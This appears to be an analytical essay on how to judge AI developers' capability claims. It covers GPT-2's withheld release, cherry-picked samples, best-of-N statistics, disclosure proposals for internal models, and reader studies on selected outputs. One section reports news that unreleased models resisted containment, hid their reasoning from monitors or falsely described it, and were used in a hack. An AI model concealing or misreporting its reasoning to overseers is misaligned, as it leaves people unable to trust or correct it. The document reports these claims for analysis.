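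While the model remains private, a warning is also harder for outsiders to disprove than an ordinary boast. If no harm follows, the developer can say that its caution worked.

A warning can be true even if the company profits from it, and a new ability that deserves credit may well be dangerous too. But because of the incentive, the public should give little weight to a developer's claim that its own model is dangerous, and should look for evidence that would have been different if the model were harmless.

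### How a sincere developer would behave

A worried developer and one looking for publicity could publish the same announcement, so readers need other evidence to distinguish them, such as the work done beforehand. Delip Rao, an expert on text generation, complained to The Verge that OpenAI had not "spent enough time proving it was actually dangerous". Rao said that false news rarely needs good prose, because much of it is copied in pieces from other stories, and that spam filters check a sender's address and recent activity as well as the writing. Brundage answered that OpenAI had consulted outside experts, but most of its published evidence on misuse came from the studies it ran after the announcement.

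One might also expect a sincere developer to go first to the people best able to contradict it. OpenAI briefed journalists under an embargo, which angered even some researchers who agreed with its decision to hold the model back. Shevlane quotes one who thought OpenAI had explained its reasons "to the wrong audience (the media)". OpenAI answered that misuse was a problem for governments and the public as well as for researchers. That is a fair reason to talk to reporters, but it does not explain why more specialists could not test the full model at the same time.

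Other evidence favours OpenAI. Shevlane's interviews suggest that its staff were worried in private. A senior member of OpenAI, called Cameron in the thesis, recalled colleagues saying that the model should not come out before the American elections of November 2018. When posting samples for other staff, Cameron noted which attempt had produced each one, so that cherry-picking would not mislead anyone. Cameron is an interested party, but these recollections are specific, and Cameron volunteered less flattering things as well, such as that the decision was partly "a symbolic thing". When Google researchers described generating long, realistic articles as an exciting application, Cameron and others wanted to speak first and set the terms of the discussion.

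OpenAI probably was worried, and it also wanted attention, because a warning has no effect if nobody hears it. But sincerity does not make the samples more representative. Somebody who sincerely wants to warn the public will choose the most alarming outputs, which are likely to be the most impressive too.

Brundage conceded part of the criticism, saying that OpenAI had meant to describe both what GPT-2 could do and the risks of a broader class of more powerful systems, and "should have been more precise on that distinction". The distinction matters for public judgement because readers took the unicorn story as proof that GPT-2 itself was dangerous. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, defended the exercise as practice. He told MIT Technology Review that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that if there were none, somebody had to create them. Oren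 Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, applauded the intention in the same article but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

The announcement did teach one of Lipton's readers that machines could write long, coherent passages. The reader, who directed a health communication centre at Northwestern University and had published on machine learning in the 1980s, also admitted to having fallen for the hype to some extent. Lipton replied that the public should certainly hear about such progress, but not through a splashy press release mixed with a poorly explained policy.

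Clark looked back on GPT-2 in 2024, after moving to Anthropic. An excerpt in *GPT2, five years on* shows that he had grown wary of policies based on confident predictions of danger. He still supported one recommendation from the original announcement, that governments should measure the abilities of AI systems and monitor their effects on society, and he had since argued that third parties should do some of the measuring.

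## The case that withheld models leave the public behind

Zhang feared that OpenAI's chosen samples would make GPT-2 look better than it was. By 2026 many people in the AI industry were worried instead that the public would underestimate AI. Most people judge AI by the products they have used, while companies use their strongest models internally before anyone else can try them, so on this view public opinion and policy lag behind what AI can already do. When a company publishes striking results from a model that nobody outside the company can use, people compare them with the chatbot they know and suspect hype.

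### Judging AI by a free chatbot

In *Something big is happening in AI*, Shumer (2026) compared judging AI by the free version of ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone. Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing tools, thought the free version was more than a year behind what subscribers could use. Shumer argued that people who were unimpressed by ChatGPT in 2023 had been right at the time, but that their opinion was now out of date.

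Axios' *The three realities of AI* (2026) quoted a similar complaint from Andrej Karpathy, a former AI leader at OpenAI and Tesla, who saw "a growing gap in understanding of AI capability". He thought many people had based their opinion on a single session with the free version. In July, Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots* (2026) reported that nearly half of American adults used chatbots, most often to look up information, and that only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid for it.

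Few people use the best products, but mostly not because companies withhold them. Anyone with $20 a month could try the models Shumer recommended. Even subscribers might not notice much difference if they only wanted help with an email, because companies had designed their newest models mainly for programming, research and cybersecurity.

Withholding a model adds a further delay, and the length of that delay matters. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in September that the big AI companies work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and have early data on future models months ahead. A few weeks make little difference to someone whose opinion of AI dates from 2024. The argument is stronger for a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which most people still could not use months after Anthropic described it.

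Enthusiasts can also use this argument to explain away any failure. If a chatbot disappoints, they can say the user tried the wrong version, and nobody can check when the better version is private. Many people who make the argument also sell AI, and Shumer's first piece of practical advice was to sign up for a paid chatbot.

People sometimes dismiss warnings about AI as hype, but they can also take them seriously without trying an unreleased model. As Axios noted, AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, so critics accuse them of hypocrisy or "fear-based marketing". But that same week, a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could end humanity. His warning had 142 million views on X, and politicians from both American parties called for action, including Senator Ted Cruz, who usually wants to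 speed AI up.

### Iterative deployment as public education

OpenAI responds to the lag with iterative deployment, releasing each new model to the public and learning from its use before releasing the next. Iterative deployment covers successive models, unlike the GPT-2 release, which staggered different sizes of one model.

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is an early statement of the idea. It called first-hand experience of the latest systems "invaluable for understanding their capabilities and implications". OpenAI had recently ended the waiting list for GPT-3. But most of the paper's evidence was about what the developer had learned. OpenAI had prepared for political disinformation, then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 in a much wider range of ways, such as advertising dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. It had also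 limited the length of texts because it feared long misleading articles. A pilot study showed that the limits did little to reduce violations, and OpenAI came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be a greater risk, much as Zelikman had argued in 2019.

In early 2023 OpenAI extended the argument to everyone else, writing that a gradual transition would let people and policymakers understand what was happening and "personally experience the benefits and downsides" of AI while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) claimed that the policy had already worked, because people with first-hand experience had joined the debate more effectively than they would have without it. That is plausible, but OpenAI offered no measurement to support it.

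Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* tied the policy to a belief about how AI progresses. If very powerful AI arrived in one sudden jump, developers could only prepare by practising on weak models and treating them with "outsized caution", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. If progress is continuous, people learn from each model how to handle the next.

Miles Brundage, who had co-written the 2022 post and since left the company, disputed this history. According to The Decoder, he argued that the gradual release of GPT-2 had already followed the philosophy of iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that he also thought the new account made OpenAI more likely to release models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Brundage has a good case, since OpenAI did release GPT-2 in steps and study the effects of each. But for the first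 three months the public had only the smallest model and a page of samples, so most people could learn little from using it.

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, restated the policy in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), writing that society needs to "contend with each successive level of AI capability". He called the old worry about releasing GPT-2's weights "misplaced" but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment. The Decoder observed that the principles also serve as a justification for OpenAI's business decisions. A company that wants more users has an obvious reason to believe that using its products educates the public. In June, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) gave a different reason for wide access, that it keeps power from becoming concentrated. That could be true even if users learned nothing about what AI can do.

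The public had been able to use ChatGPT for three years when OpenAI published *AI progress and recommendations* (2025). Yet OpenAI wrote that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search", and that the difference between how most people used AI and what it could do was "immense". If so, three years of iterative deployment had taught most people rather little about the most advanced systems. Perhaps they would have known even less without it, but establishing that would require experiments on the effect of use.

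### The same remedy for opposite errors

Zhang and OpenAI's later leaders both recommend wider access, although they expect people without it to make opposite mistakes. Both can be right, because people can overestimate a model's typical output and underestimate the best that AI can now do. Someone who reads the unicorn story may think GPT-2 writes that well more often than it does. Someone who tried a free chatbot in 2024 may not believe that any AI system can finish a day's programming without help.

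The two views give conflicting advice about a developer's claims. Critics want the public to discount the claims heavily until outsiders have checked them. People who fear that the public underestimates these models reply that it already discounts the claims too much and will be unprepared if they prove true.

A few sceptical researchers could have settled most of Zhang's doubts about GPT-2 by testing it with their own prompts. Correcting a general underestimate is harder and requires wider access, because millions of people would have to try the model on demanding work.

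They would also need enough computing power. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) described an Anthropic research run that produced 31 million tokens, the pieces of words that models read and write, in about 36 hours. Parekh estimated that a $200-a-month subscription would allow about a tenth of that in the same time. A subscriber and a staff member could therefore use the same model and form very different ideas of what it can do. Parekh also concluded that what staff see differs greatly from what ordinary users will experience over the next two or three years. This complicates the argument that the public underestimates AI, because people who are unimpressed may be correctly judging the AI they will use in that time.

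### The Axios report of November 2026

In *AI employees sound alarm*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios about unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and that staff found difficult or impossible to contain or control in tests. Some of the most advanced models had hidden their reasoning from the people monitoring them or given them a false account of it. Staff and outside researchers were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all.

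OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", because the company's responsibility begins in training and covers its own use of a model. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In Mills's account, neither spokesperson disputed that the internal models were far ahead.

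Readers in 2019 at least had eight samples of GPT-2's writing and a count of attempts. Readers of Mills's article had no outputs supporting its central claim, only the testimony of people they could not identify. Two dozen sources is a lot for a news story but a small part of the staff of two big companies, and alarmed employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so "many employees" could mean a tenth of them or most of them.

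The testimony still deserves some weight. A claim that the models are powerful makes both companies look good, but a claim that their own staff cannot control them could cost the companies sales. Mills also pointed to results that were already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an OpenAI model had helped to produce hundreds of other proofs, and unreleased models had been behind the hacking of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the system that wrote it, but a proof does not show whether staff can control that system. The hacking is more relevant to control, although one incident cannot show how often control fails.

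If companies kept their best models to themselves, iterative deployment would stop at the strongest model they were willing to release. OpenAI allowed for this in 2023, when it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the dangers of deployment came to outweigh the benefits. It later suggested limiting a risky model to trusted users, or releasing tools and technologies the model had developed instead of the model itself. The public might then see new medicines and mathematical proofs, but the company would again choose which results to show.

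Six days after Mills's article, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed continuing to build smarter AI while limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Outsiders could hardly tell whether a company was keeping to such a limit unless they knew what its internal models could do.

### Disclosing what internal models can do

A developer can describe a model's abilities without letting anyone use it. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, proposed a list of what companies should reveal about models that they use for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or producing training data. The list covers how staff use the models, what safeguards are in place and who oversees them, as well as four questions about ability:

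| What the developer would disclose | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| How its internal models are related to its public ones | What safety training they probably received |
| Their scores on a few public tests relevant to automating AI research | Whether ability has jumped |
| The share of internal computing for running models that goes to them | How much the company relies on them, and how fast it is automating research |
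| Broad differences from the public models in important fields, such as cyber-attack | How far public experience is out of date |

Companies would report test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. Charnock and colleagues acknowledged that these reports could reveal a company's research strategy and push rivals to go faster. They suggested that companies publish summaries, delay some details, and give the most sensitive information only to regulators or to outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements.

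Existing rules only partly address internal models. California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send the state quarterly summaries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to describe how they have used a model, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues found that neither specifies what information about internal models a company should disclose or make public.

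Confidential reports could correct government policy without changing public opinion. Published scores would reach more people, but they mean little to non-specialists, and Charnock and colleagues noted that the strongest models may be close to the maximum score on some of the tests they recommend. Once both the public and the internal model are near that maximum, readers can no longer tell from the scores which is more capable.

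A plain description may therefore help the public more. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that its Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained that this meant Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A reader can understand that without knowing any of the tests. But the company still writes the description, so somebody independent needs to see the evidence, as the evaluator METR did when Anthropic gave it internal material for a report on sabotage risk.

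### How to tell underrating from overrating

Most of the evidence that the public underestimates AI is about how people use it, which doesn't reliably show what they believe about it. Someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes may still know that other systems prove theorems.

The surveys do not settle the matter either. In an Elon University survey reported by The Decoder, about half of the American adults who used language models thought the models were smarter than themselves. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users simply think AI is weak, but they are not necessarily overestimating it, since a model may well know more than the person answering. Axios cited a Pew survey in which 63% of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly. They may have meant its abilities, or its adoption by employers and schools.

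A proper test would compare people's expectations of a particular model with its actual performance. While the model was private, researchers could ask a representative sample of people how often it would complete a specified task, such as fixing a bug in a program on the first attempt. Once outsiders could run the model, the researchers would measure its success rate and see whether most people had underrated or overrated it. Before answering, half the sample could see outputs selected by the developer, which would show whether such outputs push estimates too high or hardly change them.

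The same people should also estimate the success rate of a model already on sale. If they underestimated it just as much, withholding would not be the cause, and release alone probably wouldn't correct the error. Researchers would need to ask about several kinds of task, because people might expect too much of a chatbot's factual answers and too little of its programming, and these errors could cancel out in an average.

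If a model never leaves the company, outsiders would have to measure its success rate on site and be free to publish the result.

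## What a selected output can and cannot show

Readers have to infer a private model's success rate (the share of single attempts that come out well) from what the developer publishes until an outsider measures it. How much a good output reveals about that rate depends on how the developer chose the output. Even a perfectly rational reader cannot make up for missing information about how it was chosen.

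### A weak model and a strong one

Suppose a model answers a certain prompt well with probability p, and each attempt is independent of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one good output is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a weak model succeeds one time in ten (p = 0.1) and a strong one half the time (p = 0.5), and a reader sees one good output without knowing which model wrote it. If the developer ran the model once and published the result, the strong model was five times as likely to produce a good output. A reader who initially thought the two models equally likely should now be about 83% confident that the strong one wrote it. If the developer made ten attempts and published the best, the ratio falls to about 1.5 to 1 and the reader's confidence to about 61%.

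| Attempts | Chance that the weak model has a good output to show | Chance that the strong model does | Odds in favour of the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.500 | 5 to 1 |
| 5 | 0.410 | 0.969 | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.999 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 25 | 0.928 | 1.000 | 1.08 to 1 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 to 1 |

If the developer does not say how many attempts were made, and there could easily have been a hundred, one good output should hardly change the reader's mind about which model produced it.

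A selected output is much better evidence that a model can do something at all than of how often it can. A hopeless model that succeeds once in a million attempts would produce a good output in ten tries only about once in 100,000 cases. A good best-of-ten output therefore favours even the weak model over the hopeless one by about 65,000 to 1. A good best-of-N output shows that the success rate is probably not far below 1 in N, but not how far above it might be. Lowe's admiration for the unicorn story was therefore reasonable, even though the story was a selected output.

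A poor selected output can be more informative than a good one. If the best of ten is still bad, the evidence favours the weak model by about 357 to 1, because the strong model almost never fails ten times running. OpenAI made 25 attempts at GPT-2's speech by a resurrected Kennedy, and the one it published still became incoherent. A model that wrote a clean version more than about 11% of the time would have had less than a 5% chance of failing all 25 times. Applying this to GPT-2 assumes that OpenAI would have published a clean version if it had one, which seems likely.

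### Why the count is not enough

Suppose a developer reports that a sample took ten tries. If the developer stopped at the first good output, the first nine tries failed. The probability of this is 0.9^9 × 0.1, or about 3.9%, for the weak model and 0.5^10, or about 0.1%, for the strong model. The evidence then favours the weak model by about 40 to 1.

But the developer may have decided to make ten attempts and publish the best. Several of the other nine may have been good too, and the evidence favours the strong model 1.5 to 1. The same output and count can thus support opposite conclusions, so a developer should disclose its stopping rule as well as the count. OpenAI's notes on its GPT-2 samples gave only the number of tries.

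Readers need to know how the other nine outputs turned out. A developer that reported exactly one good output in ten attempts would provide the same 40-to-1 evidence for the weak model as one that stopped at its first success on the tenth attempt. "One good output in ten" is therefore a more useful label than "best of ten".

### When quality is a matter of degree

The quality of most samples is a matter of degree. Suppose readers score each output, and a model's scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The standard deviation measures how widely the scores spread around their mean. On average, the best of 10 outputs is about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 25 about 2.0 and the best of 100 about 2.5. A developer therefore gains most from its first few extra tries.

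Suppose one model's outputs score 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and another's average 60, with a standard deviation of 5. The best of 25 outputs from either model will score about 70, so a page of selected samples would make the two look equally good. Somebody who uses each model once should expect a score of 50 from the first and 60 from the second. The page would also leave out the worst of the 25, which would score about 30 for the first model and 50 for the second.

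Developers can select among models as well as among outputs. Chatbot Arena was a website that ranked models by asking visitors to choose between two anonymous answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Experiments on the site confirmed that submitting several versions gave an advantage, even when the versions were identical.

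### Why silence should count against a developer

In theory, developers should volunteer the number of attempts behind a published sample. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published the argument for this in 1981. Suppose four developers publish equally good samples that took 1, 5, 25 and 100 tries. If nobody gives a number, readers assume something in between, so the developer that needed one try gains by announcing it. Readers can then work out that the others needed at least five, so the developer that needed five gains by disclosing its count too, followed by the one that needed 25. Only the developer that needed 100 stays silent, and readers can infer that it needed the most tries. Economists call this unravelling, and it implies that a rational reader who finds no count should assume a high one.

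The argument holds only if developers know how many attempts they made and readers can trust the number they report. Neither is certain with AI outputs. Staff who try out a model informally may keep no record, in which case their silence doesn't suggest they are hiding something, though the true number could still be large. And because only the developer sees the attempts it discards, it could label the best of a hundred "first try", risking only its reputation.

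Selection can even help readers who know about it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares an evaluator who sees one random result with one who sees the best of a known number of results. Its examples include an exam in which candidates choose which questions to answer. If the random variation follows a normal distribution, the best result is more informative than a random one, and becomes more so as the number of attempts grows.

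This happens because the top of a bell curve thins out quickly, so the best of ten attempts varies less than a single attempt, with a standard deviation about 0.59 times as large. If a reader knew that a sample from the erratic model above was the best of ten, they could subtract 15 points and estimate the model's average with a typical error of about 6 points, compared with 10 for a random output. Selection has the opposite effect under an exponential distribution, in which most results are mediocre and a few are far better. The best of ten then depends heavily on whether one of those rare results turned up, and Di Tillio and colleagues showed that selection leaves the evaluator worse off.

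Readers of AI samples rarely know enough to benefit from this. They would need to know how much the model's outputs vary and, fairly precisely, how many attempts were made. A reader who cannot tell a best-of-10 from a best-of-100 is unsure of the model's average by one standard deviation, which more than cancels the gain.

The developer must also publish its best output even if that output is bad. If the weak and strong models are equally likely beforehand, someone guessing from one random output which model wrote it will be wrong 30% of the time. With the best of three, the error rate falls to about 20%, mainly because the strong model seldom fails three times in a row. But if the developer publishes nothing when all three attempts fail, it removes the cases that made the best of three informative.

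### How much repeated tries help on real tests

Where a computer can check an answer, researchers can measure the effect of selection directly. They call the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries pass@k. To estimate it, they generate N outputs for each problem, count the number c that are correct, and calculate

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b items from a. This gives the chance that k outputs taken at random from the N include a correct one, and the researchers then average it over all the problems.

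In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had an open model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, repair real software faults from the SWE-bench Lite test. It solved 15.9% of them with one try each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one try. With five tries, the DeepSeek model solved 29.6%, more than GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved with one, at less than a third of the cost. But Pythia, a family of small models, solved no problems on a programming-contest test, even with 10,000 tries at each.

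All these models are now old, but the pattern persists in the models of 2026. In Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), *Multi-step SWE*, a model had to carry a software project through 5 to 15 dependent steps and pass every one. In Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), *CWE-bench*, it had to find and repair security flaws without any hint of where they were. Both tests gave every model four tries at each task, and in both the extra tries reversed the order of some models:

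| Test | Model | Average success in one try | Solved at least once in four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step projects | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.8% | 24.6% |
| Multi-step projects | Gemini 4 Argon | 10.1% | 27.5% |
| Security repairs | GPT-6 Astra | 64.2% | 72.8% |
| Security repairs | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 57.6% | 73.6% |

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues report that Astra got 138 of the 250 security repair tasks right in all four tries, more than any other model. It therefore had less to gain from repeated tries, and someone who saw only each model's successes would rank DeepSeek slightly above it.

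The difference is starker in *Bank-World* (2026), a test of banking work that gave models eight attempts at each of 25 tasks. In one setting, Gemini completed 19 tasks at least once and Opus completed 17, but Opus completed six tasks on all eight attempts and Gemini completed none that consistently. A page of selected successes would show only that a model had completed a task at least once, while a bank would care more about whether it did so every time.

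On real tests, as in the worked example, the scores of weak and strong models converge as the number of tries grows. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards correct answers. On factual questions, the trained models had a large advantage with up to 64 tries, but the gap narrowed as the number approached 256. Luck can explain some of this convergence when there are few possible answers. In *Beyond Pass@k* (2025), a model without such training solved every problem in one set, but it had 8,192 tries and the set had only 30 different answers.

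### Problems differ in difficulty

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N applies to one prompt. It gives badly wrong results if p is a model's average score on a whole test, because some problems are easy for the model and others are beyond it. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), GPT-5 solved 29% of a set of very hard mathematics problems in a single run. If every problem had the same 29% chance of being solved, two runs would have solved about 50% at least once, and 32 runs practically all. In fact, two runs solved 35% and 32 runs solved 46%. Epoch AI then picked ten of the unsolved problems at random and gave GPT-5 another 100 tries at each, and it solved none.

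This limits how far a reader can generalise from a sample. The number of tries for the unicorn prompt is evidence about that prompt and perhaps similar ones, but not about any prompts OpenAI tried and dropped.

Users may also be unable to select outputs as the developer did for the showcase. In the study by Brown and colleagues, one small model given 10,000 tries for each problem found the right answer at least once for 95.3% of a set of mathematics problems. When a program picked one final answer without access to the correct answers, using either a vote among the model's answers or a second model that scored them, it was right only about 40% of the time. A developer's staff can recognise a good story or look up the right answer, but someone who asks a question because they don't know the answer often cannot pick out the best output, and so should expect the quality of a typical one.

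### Reporting rules for selected outputs

Some of the most impressive recent selected outputs are in mathematics, where a proof is convincing no matter how many attempts came before it. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI published results on ten open problems in August 2026, produced by Astra, a model it had not yet released. All ten came with certificates in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The certificates show that the results are correct, but not how often the model fails.

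Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, called such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They quoted the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not". They therefore fixed the budget and the list of problems before they started, choosing 68 unsolved conjectures, mostly posed by Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with up to $300 to spend. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two, and the four other models settled none.

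Further attempts, with larger budgets and varying settings, brought Astra's total to five, including a question that Erdős had posed in 1931. The five results took more than $220,000 of computing, compared with roughly $20,000 for the original test. An announcement of the five solutions alone would have been true and deserved attention, but it would have left out the 63 conjectures that Astra did not settle, on which Adamczewski and Bloom had recorded 172 further completed attempts.

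A denominator is useful only if readers know what it counts. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 results from a list of 700 Erdős problems as a success rate. Some of the 13 were solutions the AI had found in existing literature, and nobody had separately confirmed that all 700 problems were still open.

Developers who want to publish samples can choose among several rules, which reveal different things:

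| What the developer publishes | What readers learn | What they still cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The number of tries, the stopping rule and the number of prompts tried | Roughly how often the model succeeds | What the failures look like |
| A cherry-pick ratio | How heavily the developer selected overall | Which prompts were difficult |
| The first output for each prompt | What one ordinary attempt produces | How much the outputs vary |
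| A random sample of outputs for a fixed list of prompts | The average, the spread and the common failures | The best the model can do |

The cherry-pick ratio, a measure associated with the AI researcher Kory Mathewson, compares the number of outputs shown with the number generated. OpenAI's GPT-2 showcase would have a ratio of 8 in 70 if its notes counted every attempt. The ratio is easy to print beside a sample and easy for a journalist to repeat. But it combines samples that took one try with samples that took 25, so a developer should also give the number of tries for each sample.

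Random samples are far more informative than selected outputs for the space they take. Suppose the developer of the strong model makes ten attempts and five are good, which is its most likely result. If it publishes only the best, the evidence favours the strong model over the weak one by 1.5 to 1. If it publishes all ten, the ratio rises to about 165 to 1. The developer has already paid to generate the other nine outputs, so publishing them would add almost no expense, though it would cause some embarrassment.

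For tasks with a clear pass mark, developers can report success rates instead of printing every output. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a test of coding models, reports how often a model succeeds in at least one of three tries, how often it succeeds on average, and how often it succeeds in all three. The last rate was often only a third to a half of the first. Reporting all three would be useful for a withheld model, because the first is relevant to targeted misuse and the other two to ordinary use.

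Popular side-by-side demonstrations of AI models often leave out the exact version, the settings and the time each model took. In *The Single-File Test*, Cabezas Palacios (2026) gave 17 prompts for small web applications to four families of models over eight weeks, accepted the first output each time, and allowed no retries or requests for repairs. Cabezas Palacios published each comparison video with a post that stated this rule and gave the timings and scores, along with screenshots of the original chats.

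The protocol is cheap enough for a journalist or a hobbyist to copy, but its results depend heavily on chance because it uses only one output per prompt. The study had just one human scorer, who sometimes knew which model had made the application. A developer that adopted the first-output rule would also need to publish its list of prompts before running the model, or let someone else write them.

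## How readers judge selected and unselected outputs

Köbis and Mossink directly tested whether selecting a model's best outputs, as a developer might, changes what readers think. They had GPT-2 produce a batch of poems, showed some readers the best and others a random draw, and compared the readers' judgements.

### Poems picked by hand and by chance

Köbis and Mossink ran two studies with 830 participants, including 30 amateurs who wrote poems for the first. Each amateur continued a poem from two given opening lines. Köbis and Mossink further trained one of the smaller versions of GPT-2 on the work of professional poets, had it continue the same lines, and picked its entries themselves. Readers then tried to identify the human-written poem in each of ten pairs, with €0.50 at stake. They were right 50.21% of the time, no better than chance.

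Before reading any poems, these readers rated their confidence at 62 out of 100 on average. Köbis and Mossink classed 69% of them as overconfident because their confidence rating exceeded their percentage of correct answers. The 69% is a rough estimate, since a rating of 62 on a scale from "not at all confident" to "very confident" is not a forecast of getting 62% right.

In their second study, Köbis and Mossink compared poems by the full version of GPT-2 with poems by professionals, including Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse. GPT-2 wrote several continuations of each human poem's first two lines. Some readers saw the continuation that the two researchers agreed was best, and others saw one picked at random from the same set. One sample of 185 people tried to identify the human poem, and a separate sample of 384 said which poem they preferred.

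| Average out of ten pairs | GPT-2 poem drawn at random | GPT-2 poem chosen by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Readers identified the human poem | 6.55 | 5.37 |
| Readers preferred the human poem | 6.69 | 6.23 |

Guessing would give five correct answers, so selecting the poems removed about three quarters of readers' advantage over guessing. Selection had less effect on which poems readers preferred. The selected poems beat the professional ones in 38% of contests, and the random poems did so in 33%. Perhaps the researchers were better at excluding poems with obvious giveaways than at finding ones that could compete with Angelou's.

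It would be a little too strong to say that readers could not detect the chosen poems at all. Their score of 5.37 was not significantly above five, but it came close, and a second statistical test gave only weak support to the idea that they were purely guessing. The difference between the two groups is the solid result. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two conditions, but the figures and the rest of the text agree.)

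This time Köbis and Mossink asked readers after the test to estimate how many answers they had got right, and paid €0.50 for a correct estimate. The average estimate was 5.99, the average score was 5.94, and only 39% of readers overestimated their score. Köbis and Mossink attribute the improvement to the payment. But these readers had also just worked through ten pairs of poems, while those in the first study had rated themselves before seeing any, so the experience may have helped as much as the payment.

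### News stories from Cornell

Kreps and McCain, OpenAI's partners at Cornell, asked readers whether a news story was credible rather than who had written it. They selected the stories by hand in the first round. According to Solaiman and colleagues, readers found stories from the 355-million-parameter GPT-2 credible about 66% of the time. The rate for the two larger models was about 75%, statistically similar to the rate for real *New York Times* articles.

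OpenAI had given slightly different numbers in its six-month update that August: 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, and 83% found the real ones credible. OpenAI did not say which size of model wrote the articles, so the 72% is compatible with the later figures. The 11-point gap is harder to reconcile with the reported tie between GPT-2's articles and real ones. They could both be true, because with about 100 readers in each group a gap of that size would fall just short of statistical significance.

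The accounts of how Kreps and McCain selected the stories also vary. One footnote in the November report says they kept the three or four most readable out of 20, and another says the best two or three out of 25. The August update says only that a person "periodically selected some". They may have used different rules in different rounds, but all these percentages are for GPT-2 stories that a person selected. The discrepancy matters little because, if quality follows a bell curve, either rule raises the average quality of the stories shown by roughly one and a half standard deviations.

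The second round involved no hand-picking. OpenAI used each model to generate 300 stories from the first sentence of a *New York Times* report about a seized North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 readers each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. Kreps and McCain combined the three ratings into a score from 1 to 10.

| Size of GPT-2 | Selected stories: readers who found them credible | Unselected stories: mean credibility out of 10 |
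|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | about 66% | 6.07 |
| 774 million | about 75% | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | about 75% | 6.91 |

The two columns use different measures, so they cannot show how much selection helped. But the unselected stories did rather well, with a mean of 6.91, which corresponds to an average rating of almost 3 out of 4. Many readers wrote that they could not follow a logical thread, and some suspected fake news, yet none said they thought the story was not written by a human. Readers often explained away the errors they noticed if the events seemed plausible, but one objected to a story in which the United States and North Korea had fought "2 long and bitter nuclear wars".

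The largest model's average score was only 0.19 points above that of the next largest, the 774-million-parameter model, and the difference was not statistically significant. Kreps and McCain saw a larger gap at the top of the scale. For the largest model, 19 readers gave a 10 and 19 gave a 9, compared with 14 and 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. They concluded that the largest model's advantage lay in its best stories. This is plausible, since a bigger model might produce excellent stories more often while still producing many muddled ones.

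There is only thin evidence that the largest model's best outputs were better than the smaller model's. The difference comes down to ten readers out of 400, and a gap that size would arise by chance nearly one time in five. Because each reader rated a single story, a perfect score may also reflect a generous reader rather than an excellent story. In the first round, only the best outputs were kept, so a real advantage should have appeared there, but the two models came out level. Kreps and McCain would have needed several readers for each story to separate good stories from lenient readers.

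### Whether newer models still need the help

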